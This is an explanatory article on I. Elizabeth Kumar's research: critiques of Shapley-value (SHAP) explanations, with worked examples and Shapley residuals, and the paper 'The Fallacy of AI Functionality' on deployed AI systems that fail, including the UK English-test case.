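# I. Elizabeth Kumar on the fallacy of AI functionality and on explanation methods

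## Kumar's research, and how Shapley values are used to explain a model

I. Elizabeth Kumar, who also goes by Lizzie Kumar, is a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate systems that make decisions with machine learning. She is known for two arguments, both developed with co-authors. The first is that Shapley values, numbers from game theory that data scientists use to judge which inputs mattered to a model, often do not mean what their users think. The second, which concerns policy, is that many AI systems in use do not do the job they are sold or run to do, although debate about AI tends to assume that they do.

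Kumar took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Scripps College and a master's in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She began her doctorate at the University of Utah under Suresh Venkatasubramanian. *Scientific Sleuth Searches for the Truth Behind AI Algorithms* (2021), a profile by the ARCS Foundation, a charity that supported her, describes her as a doctoral candidate at Utah. She finished at Brown University, again under Venkatasubramanian. Brown Computer Science's *PhD Theses* lists a 2024 dissertation on explainability, fairness and evaluation in machine learning by an "Indra Kumar", with the same adviser, which is almost certainly hers. She then went to Stanford Health Policy as a postdoc with Sherri Rose. An undated page from Rose's Health Policy Data Science Lab lists her as a postdoctoral scholar.

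Kumar told the ARCS Foundation that developers often lack "a deep understanding of what certain metrics can and can't tell them" about their own algorithms. Someone who misreads a metric may deploy a system that seems to perform well but then fails in practice. She added that the results could be fatal in medicine.

Her main papers, all of them joint work, are these:

- Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argued that Shapley values are a poor general measure of a feature's importance.
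- Leif Hancox-Li and Kumar, in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), drew lessons for such methods from feminist epistemology.
- Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals* (2021), proposed a way to measure what a Shapley value leaves out.
- Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst, in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), attacked the assumption that deployed AI works.
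- Kumar, Keegan Hines and John Dickerson, in *Equal credit opportunity in algorithms* (2022), compared research on algorithmic fairness with US fair lending rules.
- Cyrus Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian, in *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024), analysed what training for fairness between groups does to a model the groups share.
- Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, in *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (2024), argued that courts must look into how a technology's makers designed it.

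### A model, its features and a single prediction

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes numbers as input and returns a number. Van Batenburg's *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) uses the example of a bank loan. The inputs, called features, might be an applicant's current debt, their number of children and whether they live with their parents, and the output might be the amount the bank will lend. Feature attribution gives each feature a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output, usually for one person at a time.

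A model that is a weighted sum of a few features needs no special explanation method, because people can read the weights directly. But as Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the most accurate models on large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret, such as deep neural networks or collections of many decision trees. The reasons for wanting an explanation are strongest where such models replace a human decision-maker. Kumar and colleagues mention the worry that an opaque model may hide illegal bias, or may have learned a signal that exists only by accident in its training data. They also list motives from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas that have less to do with debugging. People may feel that, as a matter of dignity, they are owed an explanation of a decision about them, or they may want to know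 how to get a different result next time or to argue about whether the model's rules are justifiable at all.

Many attribution methods share one form. They replace the complicated model, near the prediction in question, with a simple sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is a starting value, and φᵢ is the number assigned to feature i. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods fit this form. One of them, LIME, switches features of a given input on and off and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. Another, DeepLIFT, compares each input with a reference value the user picks. These methods can give different φs for the same prediction, and before 2017 it was often unclear which to prefer.

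### The Shapley value

Game theory offered a way to choose. A cooperative game has N players and a rule v that gives the payoff v(S) that any group of players S, called a coalition, can earn by working together. The empty coalition earns nothing. The problem is how the players should divide the total if they all work together.

The answer that bears Lloyd Shapley's name is to let the players join one by one. Each newcomer receives whatever their arrival adds to the payoff, which is their marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). That depends on who is already there, so one repeats the exercise for every possible order of arrival and takes the average. Many orders put the same players ahead of player i, and collecting them gives the usual formula:

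φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of the N! possible orders in which the players in S come before i and all the others come after. There are |S|! ways to arrange the players before i and (N − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after.

What gives the formula its authority is that no other division of the payoff satisfies all of the following axioms:

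- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the payoff of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of their values in the two.

Any game is a sum of simple games, each worth a fixed amount c if every member of a particular team is present and zero otherwise. In each simple game, players outside the team are dummies and get zero. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is c divided by the size of the team. Additivity then fixes each player's value in the original game as the sum of their shares in the simple games.

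### From game theory to SHAP

To explain a model with Shapley values, one treats its features as the players and its prediction as the payoff. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and restated the case for it as three conditions suited to models. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the starting value sum to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution goes up or stays the same whatever other features are present, its attribution does not go down. They proved that, among methods of the additive form, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

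The uniqueness result was appealing because it looked like a proof that one method was right and the rest broke some reasonable rule. Practitioners had faced half a dozen rival methods, each with settings that its inventors had chosen by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee themselves concluded that methods not based on Shapley values violate local accuracy, consistency or both. In a 2018 follow-up, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Lee called uniqueness "strong motivation" to use SHAP for models made of decision trees, where the only earlier method for single predictions failed consistency. Another attraction, according to Van Batenburg, is that a user can judge the axioms without understanding the formula. By October 2025 the 2017 paper had more than 29,000 citations.

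The theorem needed some repair. Lundberg and Lee had relied on a result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young and claimed that consistency made the symmetry axiom redundant. Van Batenburg found a counterexample and gave a full proof of uniqueness with symmetry restored. This matters little in practice, since the formula stays the same and most users would accept symmetry anyway. The theorem has a much more important condition, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes explicit. Shapley values are unique only once somebody has specified the game.

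### The value function

In a textbook game, the payoffs are given. A model comes with only one of them, the output when every feature has its actual value. The Shapley formula also requires the model's output when features are missing, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes, but most models cannot run with missing inputs. Someone therefore has to decide how to define, for example, the amount the bank's model would lend to a person whose debt is known but whose number of children is not. The rule they choose is called the value function.

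An early approach was to train a separate model for every subset of features, which quickly becomes impractical because 20 features have more than a million subsets. The usual approach now is to keep a single model, fill in the missing features with many plausible values, and average the outputs. There are two main ways to choose those values.

A conditional value function fills in the unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones. In symbols, v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], the average output among cases that match this one on the features in S. If the bank knows that an applicant has large debts, it fills in the number of children from people with large debts.

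An interventional value function ignores that information and draws the missing features without regard to the known ones. It is defined as v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], where X_rest stands for the missing features. The bank holds the applicant's debt fixed and draws the number of children from all its customers. The name comes from causal inference, where intervening on a variable means setting it by hand, so that it no longer depends on the others.

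In both cases the empty coalition is worth the model's average output. Subtracting that average from every payoff makes the empty coalition worth zero, and the Shapley values then add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

If the features are independent of one another, the two value functions agree. For a linear model, each feature's Shapley value is then its weight times the difference between its actual value and its average, which few people would dispute. Correlation makes the two functions differ, as an example from *Shapley Residuals* shows. The model is f = x₁ + 3x₂, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation α. The output to be explained is 4, at the point (1, 1). With the interventional function, the attributions are 1 and 3, the same as the model's weights. With the conditional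 function, learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected value of x₂ from 0 to α, so x₁ alone is worth 1 + 3α, while x₂ alone is worth 3 + α. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of 1 + α and 3 − α, or 1.5 and 2.5 when the correlation is 0.5. Both pairs of attributions add up to 4, and each satisfies the axioms for its own game.

Using SHAP does not settle the choice between the conditional and interventional functions, partly because its software does not always follow its definition. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, estimates them by assuming that features are independent. Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this amounts to computing an interventional function. They therefore classify methods by what the algorithm computes rather than what its inventors intended. They class KernelSHAP as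 interventional and the standard form of TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, as conditional.

### A worked example

Kumar and colleagues use a small model in their 2021 paper that one can work through by hand:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃

The features are independent, each with mean 0, and the prediction to explain is f(1, 1, 1) = 3. Because the features are independent, the two value functions give the same payoffs, and the average of a product is the product of the averages. We can therefore compute the payoffs of all eight coalitions by replacing every unknown feature with 0.

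| Known features | f with 0 for each unknown feature | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 + 2·0·0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 + 2·0·0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 + 2·1·0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 + 2·0·1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 + 2·1·0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 + 2·0·1 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃ | 0 + 2·1·1 | 2 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 + 2·1·1 | 3 |

Three features can arrive in six orders. In each order, a feature's contribution is the rise in v at the moment it joins.

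| Order of arrival | x₁ adds | x₂ adds | x₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each feature gets a Shapley value of 1, and the three values sum to 3, as efficiency requires. The axioms give the same values without a table. The game is the sum of one that has value 1 when x₁ is present and another that has value 2 when x₂ and x₃ are both present, and x₂ and x₃ split the value of the second game equally.

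The columns behind those averages differ, though. x₁ adds 1 every time, while x₂ adds nothing if it arrives before x₃ and 2 if it arrives after. This is because x₂ and x₃ interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The model x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which has no interaction, gets the same three attributions at the same point, so someone who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell the two models apart.

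## Whether Shapley values measure the importance of a feature

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues accepted the mathematics of the Shapley value but disputed its use as a measure of feature importance. The axioms determine how to divide the payoff of a game, but a person who wants to know why a model turned them down may need something else. Kumar and colleagues argued that both usual value functions have serious faults, that the additivity axiom suits only additive models, and that the resulting numbers don't give people what they want from an explanation.

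### Which value function to use

With a conditional value function, the attributions depend on which features one counts as players. For example, the model f = A·B, where A and B are independent with mean 0, outputs 1 at the point (1, 1). Knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at 0, so whichever feature comes second gets credit for the whole output. Averaged over both orders, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If a third feature C, an exact copy of B, is also a player, then knowing C is the same as knowing B, so A gets all the credit whenever it comes after either copy. A gets none only when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, so its value rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each.

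The model's output for each person in the data has not changed, but A now looks four times as important as B. Kumar and colleagues, who derived the general formulas behind this example, pointed out that this could affect a fairness audit. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking feature that always matched it, two auditors could report different figures for the same model because only one had listed C.

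Christopher Frye and colleagues had proposed a repair that uses causal knowledge. If B causes C, their method averages only over the orders in which B comes before C, and C then gets zero. In this example, A and B would not get back the values they had before C appeared, although Kumar and colleagues wrote that they would. A still arrives after B in two of the three permitted orders, so it keeps its 2/3 if those orders count equally. Kumar and colleagues' wider objection, that the attributions now vary with how much the analyst knows about causes, does not depend on this point.

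An interventional value function always gives zero attribution to a feature that the model ignores, but it uses the model's output on inputs that cannot occur. Suppose the third feature in a dataset is the product of the first two. If one holds those two fixed and draws the third from the whole dataset, it will almost never equal their product. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes this procedure as splicing data points together. The training data contained no such rows, so the model's outputs on them may be close to arbitrary, but they still enter the average. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues that exploits this. Slack's group built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the attributions looked fair.

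The best defence of the interventional function came a few months before the critique. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguished a person's real traits from the numbers fed into the model. The traits may cause one another, but the inputs cause only the output, so one can set one input without changing the others, as the interventional function does. In their example, two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is f = x₁. When both are 1, the conditional function gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/4, although the model never uses x₂, while the interventional function gives x₂ a value of 0.

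This works well as an account of the model alone, but it is less useful to someone with a question about the world. *Shapley Explanations*, an undated online text, gives the example of a loan applicant, who might ask what would happen if they resubmitted the form with a higher income written on it, or what would happen if they really earned more. The answers can differ because earning more might also raise their savings. The causal argument does not remove the danger of Slack's attack either. A model's outputs on impossible inputs are facts about the model, but we can learn little from them about how it treats real applicants.

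Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, answered the critique by name. Their group included Lundberg and Lee. They argued that each value function is right for a different purpose, and ran two tests:

- For a model of loan default, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one after another. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more.
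- For cancer research, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spreads credit across correlated genes while the model itself had kept only a few.

The loan test was almost certain to produce that result because the model was linear in the log odds of default. In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, also objected to the test's set-up because real applicants can seldom change one financial feature without changing others.

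Chen and colleagues also found the problem of the extra player in real data. They trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. When they included the index among the features to explain, the conditional function gave it some importance and reduced the importance of the other features. They thought this might be useful, since it could reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a trait its makers left out.

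In their reply, they give up on a single measure of importance for all purposes. The 2020 critique had called Shapley values ill-suited as a *general* solution, so the two sides are closer on that point than their language suggests. They still disagree about whether having to choose a measure is a defect.

### Additivity and models that are not sums

Kumar and colleagues also found a problem when features are independent, where the choice of value function makes no difference. If f = x₁·x₂ and the features are independent with mean 0, the output at (10, 0.1) is 1 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5. But adding 0.1 to x₂ doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to x₁ raises it by only 0.01. In any product of d such features, each gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value.

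The authors traced this to the additivity axiom, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient". Without it, other ways of sharing become possible, such as giving nothing to features that never contribute and equal shares to the rest. For the linear model f = x₁ + 100x₂ at (1, 1), that rule gives each feature 50.5, which doesn't show which feature has more effect. The authors think Shapley values are just as uninformative about products of features.

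As they state themselves, their complaint holds only if one reads a Shapley value as the effect of changing a feature. Without that reading, an equal split is easy to defend. Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at its average of 0, so there is no reason to give one more credit than the other. Even in a linear model, the Shapley value does not measure sensitivity, because a feature exactly at its average gets zero however large its weight. Janzing and colleagues consider zero correct, since such a feature does not move the output away from the average.

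### What people want from an explanation

Users may still want to know what a change would do, or they may want a different kind of explanation. Kumar and colleagues drew on a survey by Tim Miller, who found that people usually explain an event by contrasting it with another that did not happen. Shapley values contrast a prediction with the average prediction, but that average may be an outcome that nobody expected or that cannot occur. For example, a model that outputs only 0 or 1 can have an average of 0.3. One reply is to compare the prediction with reference cases that the user picks, a method Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly had already worked out.

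Kumar and colleagues also used an example about beetles whose wings grow long if the temperature is right and they carry at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people tend to say that the temperature was the cause, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues saw a conflict between this judgment and any method that splits the credit three ways, but the conflict is milder than they suggest. If a coalition is worth 1 when it contains the temperature and at least one mutation, and 0 otherwise, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so the temperature still gets the most credit.

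Their example about acting on Shapley values is harder to answer. Let f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2. The average output is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Someone who sees a large positive value for a feature that is already above average might try to raise that feature further, but any change to x would lower the output. The defence is that people can use other methods for this purpose, such as counterfactual explanations, which search directly for changes that would improve the result. That is a fair answer if users know not to treat SHAP as advice.

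Kumar and colleagues collected evidence suggesting that even specialists misread SHAP analyses. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists, and found that many misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Hilde Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. A defender of SHAP could argue that these findings call for better training and displays rather than a different formula. Hancox-Li and Kumar themselves mention a study by Lundberg's group in which SHAP produced explanations that fitted human intuition.

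However, explanations that fit people's intuitions can be risky. The 2020 critique describes fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched what they already believed. When some features did not match, a data scientist told them that models use "a lot of complex math".

Hancox-Li and Kumar drew recommendations from feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they can know. They want the people subject to automated decisions, especially marginalised groups, to help design the explanations. They recommend that researchers test methods on real users with real tasks and avoid a universal benchmark. They also suggest charts that make it harder to treat one reading as authoritative, for example by marking the attributions of strongly correlated features as uncertain. They do not reject axioms, but they ask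 people who use them to say which purposes the axioms serve.

### Shapley residuals

In 2021 Kumar and colleagues proposed a warning that could accompany each Shapley value. They start from an invented rule that admits applicants whose score, f = g + d − 2gd, is above 0. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. A woman who applies to the first department scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If the two features are independent and each averages 0, the Shapley value of her gender is nevertheless 0, because learning her gender before her department raises the expected score by 1, learning it afterwards lowers the expected score by 1, and the two changes average to 0.

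The Shapley residual preserves the variation that such an average hides. With three features, one can draw the game as a cube. Each corner is a coalition, marked with its payoff, and each edge joins two coalitions that differ by one feature. The number on an edge is what that feature adds when it arrives. The calculation for one feature, following a result by Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst, goes as follows:

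1. Keep the numbers on the edges where the feature arrives and set all other edges to 0. This list is the feature's gradient.
2. Find the game whose own edge numbers come closest to the gradient by least squares, meaning that the sum of the squared differences is as small as possible. In this fitted game the empty coalition is worth 0, and the full coalition is worth the feature's Shapley value.
3. Subtract the fitted edge numbers from the gradient. The remainder is the Shapley residual.

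In any game, the changes in value along any two routes from one corner to another must add up to the same total. A game can therefore match a feature's gradient exactly, leaving a residual of zero, if the feature always adds the same amount, but not if its contribution varies.

Take x₂ in the earlier example, f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where its Shapley value is 1. The least-squares fit gives these numbers:

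| Edge | Gradient of x₂ | Fitted game | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ joins without x₃ | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| x₂ joins after x₃ | 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| x₃ joins without x₂ | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₃ joins after x₂ | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Each row occurs twice in the cube, once with x₁ present and once without, and the edges where x₁ joins are all 0. The norm of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of the remainder is √(8 × 1/4) = √2 and the norm of the gradient is √(2 × 2²) = √8, so the scaled residual is √2/√8 = 0.5. x₁ adds 1 every time, so its scaled residual is 0. The residual of x₂ and x₃ taken as a pair is also 0, which shows that they interact only with each other.

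With a conditional value function, the residual also reflects dependence in the data. In the earlier linear model f = x₁ + 3x₂, both residuals have a norm of 2α, where α is the correlation. The residuals therefore grow as the Shapley values move further from the model's weights.

Kumar and colleagues tried the method on a public dataset of 20,560 records about whether an office was occupied. They trained a small decision tree on two features, the light level and the hour, and it predicted occupancy almost perfectly. One case had a light level of 320 at hour 10. The average predicted probability of occupancy was 0.24. Knowing the light level alone raised it to 0.40, a gain of 0.16. Knowing the hour alone gave 0.25, and adding the light level then cut it to 0.01, a loss of 0.24. The Shapley value of light is the average of these two changes, −0.04, which makes light look unimportant even though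 it had a large effect both times. These figures give a scaled residual of about 0.7 for light, which is a clear warning of this problem. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the same kind of cancellation as a continuing weakness of Shapley values for single predictions.

Calculating Shapley residuals exactly requires a value for every coalition of features. There are about a million coalitions with 20 features and a billion with 30, so Kumar and her coauthors put the practical limit in that range. A large residual shows that a feature's contribution varies, but not how. They ran no user study, and they acknowledged that practitioners might misread residuals just as they misread Shapley values.

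### Irrelevant features that rank first

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), who explain models with formal logic, made a more radical criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They looked for sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning that the output stays the same as long as those features keep their values, whatever values the others take. They considered only sets that lose this guarantee if any feature is dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. They found that irrelevant features can have higher Shapley values than relevant ones, and that the SHAP software almost never ranked features in the same order as the exact Shapley values did.

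Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0, and the values of features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee this whatever the value of feature 1. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant to that output. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, the largest in absolute value, while the others get −0.12 each.

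They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one. As a share of all function-input pairs, the figures are about 10% and 0.16%. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such functions exist for any number of features above a minimum of two or three. The problem can therefore occur with many features, but the proof does not establish how often it arises in trained models. All of this work assumes that every combination of feature values is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

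The main objection is to the definition of relevance. In the four-feature tree, the output can be 1 only if feature 1 is 0. Learning that it is 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, so a positive Shapley value sensibly reflects that change. Feature 1 is irrelevant only in the sense that the other three features already guarantee the result. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends the definition against the narrower challenge that only the sets with the fewest features should count. Any feature that is irrelevant under the original definition is also irrelevant under that one. This does not settle whether importance should be defined by what guarantees the result.

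In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a result that bears on the older complaint about action. It covers methods like SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference from a baseline and combine linearly across models. For rich enough classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model would respond to a change in a feature. The example f = 2 − (x − 1)² is a simple case of this failure. Running the model repeatedly on changed inputs may be a better way to answer a specific question of this kind.

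Shapley values are still used despite these problems. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which develops provable bounds on them for neural networks, calls the interventional value function "standard". But researchers now acknowledge the difficulty. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites Kumar's critique on how much the value function matters, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that different choices can give people who rely on the attributions conflicting pictures. *Regional Explanations* reports that the debate over the two value functions continues, and avoids the debate by assuming that features are independent.

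In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, the logicians Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) discuss a model with two features that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. At (1, 1), x₁ guarantees the output on its own, but its Shapley value is 0 and that of x₂ is 0.25. This is again due to cancellation, because x₁ contributes 1/4 when it is added first and −1/4 when it is added second. They now blame only the value function for such results, so their "corrected SHAP scores" keep the Shapley formula but use a new value function based on the logical definition of an explanation.

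## Whether deployed AI systems work

Even a perfect explanation of a model's output does not show whether the output is useful. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) addressed this more basic question in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argued that critics of AI often share with the companies selling it the unstated premise that deployed systems work, which they called the functionality assumption.

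A system that fails can seriously harm people. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 unemployment benefit cases as fraud. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

### What counts as working

Raji and colleagues consider three definitions of functionality and find each one incomplete. A system might work if it is fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. It might work if it does what the vendor claims, but a vendor can choose a specification too weak to solve the buyer's problem. Or it might work if it meets the expectations of everyone with a stake in it, but people also expect fairness and privacy, so this definition would turn almost any ethical complaint about AI into a complaint about functionality.

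Their weakest objection is to the "intended use" definition. A system for an impossible task is plainly unfit for its intended use, so the definition correctly classifies it as not working. The definition just doesn't distinguish it from a system that could be repaired. The classification of failures they offer instead of a definition does make that distinction. It is also more practical, since people can often agree that a system failed, and how, without agreeing on what success would have been. However, without a definition, the paper has no test for borderline cases.

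### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Many deployed AI systems fail at their job.
2. Much of the debate about AI assumes that they succeed.
3. A product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.
4. People should therefore ask whether a system works before they ask whether its use is fair, transparent or safe from misuse.

The authors support the claim about debate with a review of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found that few guidelines acknowledge that AI might not work as advertised. Guidelines about trust mostly discuss how to get the public to trust AI, which makes sense only if the AI is trustworthy.

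Research on fairness often looks for a compromise between fairness and accuracy. This assumes that the model without fairness constraints is the best available, but it may not be if its data or labels are poor. Auditors of hiring tools check that protected groups pass at no less than 80% of the usual rate, but they rarely check whether the tool can pick good employees. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" gives as another example of assuming that systems work an earlier article that its co-author Selbst wrote with Solon Barocas, which held that one can often assume a data-mined decision is at least statistically valid. Explanations have the same weakness, since telling rejected applicants how to improve their chances is useful only if the model that rejected them works.

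The authors borrow the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. For example, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, became notorious for supposedly influencing voters with personality profiles, but its product was "barely better than chance" at assigning personality scores.

### Four classes of failure

To show that systems fail, and in what ways, Raji and colleagues used a repository of AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals help to compile. It held more than 800 cases. The authors kept those in which somebody had described the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. That left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They tagged each with what had gone wrong, then merged and regrouped the tags over several rounds. Finally they chose well-known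 cases from the press and from research to illustrate the four classes that emerged:

- Impossible tasks: no system could do the job. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible link between looks and crime is bias in who gets labelled a criminal.
- Engineering failures: the developers made bad choices or carried out good ones badly. Idaho built a formula to limit Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and data that made no sense, and used what remained.
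- Deployment failures: the system breaks when it meets conditions or users that its designers did not plan for. Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely.
- Communication failures: somebody misdescribes what the system can do. ScaleFactor, a start-up, said its AI could replace small firms' accountants. Former employees said that dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand, and some customers received books full of errors.

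One product can belong to several classes. IBM trained a cancer adviser on invented patients, partly because American health records are fragmented, and the system gave "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. IBM had also marketed its Watson system as a solution to the problems of health care in general.

### The English tests

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* gives its fullest figures for a case it lists under engineering failures. In 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* found international students in the UK cheating in English exams by having other people sit them. The Home office, the interior ministry, set out to cancel the visas of anyone who had cheated. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exams, used voice recognition to look for cheaters.

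Raji and colleagues take the results from the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 UK tests (about 34,000) as "invalid" and another 39% (about 23,000) as "questionable", leaving only 3% in neither category. The Home Office began cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests, although it lacked the expertise to check the results and had not yet asked an outside expert about the voice evidence.

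Experts consulted by the National Union of Students and by the Home Office later gave estimates of the error rate that ranged from 1% to 30%. If these are shares of the "invalid" results, between 340 and 10,000 were wrong. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions. Of these, 3,600 won, but only a fraction of them did so by disproving the accusation of cheating.

The authors call this a design failure because the system gave far more weight to catching cheats than to protecting people it wrongly accused, though they admit they cannot be sure anyone tuned the voice recognition that way. The technology may have been right most of the time, even on the highest estimate of its errors. But the process around it clearly failed, because officials treated an unchecked classification as proof. The small number of successful appeals does not vindicate the software, because people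 can hardly rebut evidence they cannot inspect.

### Whether the premises hold

The 283 cases cannot show how often AI systems fail, because the authors selected them for failure. A repository of controversies leaves out systems that work, as well as failures that no journalist noticed. The authors could fairly answer that they never calculate a failure rate. They set out to challenge the assumption that AI systems work, and a large set of counterexamples is enough to show that nobody should take this for granted. But it does not support their stronger language, such as "a market saturated with dysfunctional, deployed AI products".

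Some of their evidence avoids this problem. They cite a systematic review by Nagendran and colleagues of studies that compared deep learning with doctors at reading medical images. The 81 studies that were not randomised trials compared the AI with a median of four experts. More than 90% did not give full access to their data and code, and the overall risk of bias was high. These findings show that developers often lack good evidence that a product works, which is different from showing that it fails. A hospital might reasonably refuse to buy the product for either reason.

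The evidence that people assume AI systems work is also uneven. A privacy guideline may omit performance because its writers left that to other rules. The hiring audits are better evidence because the omission affects what the auditors check. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" itself names exceptions, including the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for AI in medical software, which heavily emphasize performance.

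The third premise, that a useless product has no benefits to weigh, is true but covers fewer systems than the paper suggests. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English translation was as accurate as human translators. Outside researchers found that it was not when people judged whole documents or compared it with expert translators. It could still translate, and a reader who wants the gist of a news story needs much less accuracy than a court does. Other systems work only for some people. Columbus, Ohio, won praise for its self-driving shuttles, but people in its lower-income Linden district could not use the transport apps without a bank account, credit card or data plan. In such cases we still have to weigh benefits against harms.

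Whether a system works can depend on a setting. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches at the default confidence threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that police should use 95% or 99%. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, so the right setting depends on which mistake matters more. Raji and colleagues blame Amazon for how it sold the product. Its promotional material used thresholds of 80% or 85%, and it had buried the advice to raise them in manuals that customers did not read.

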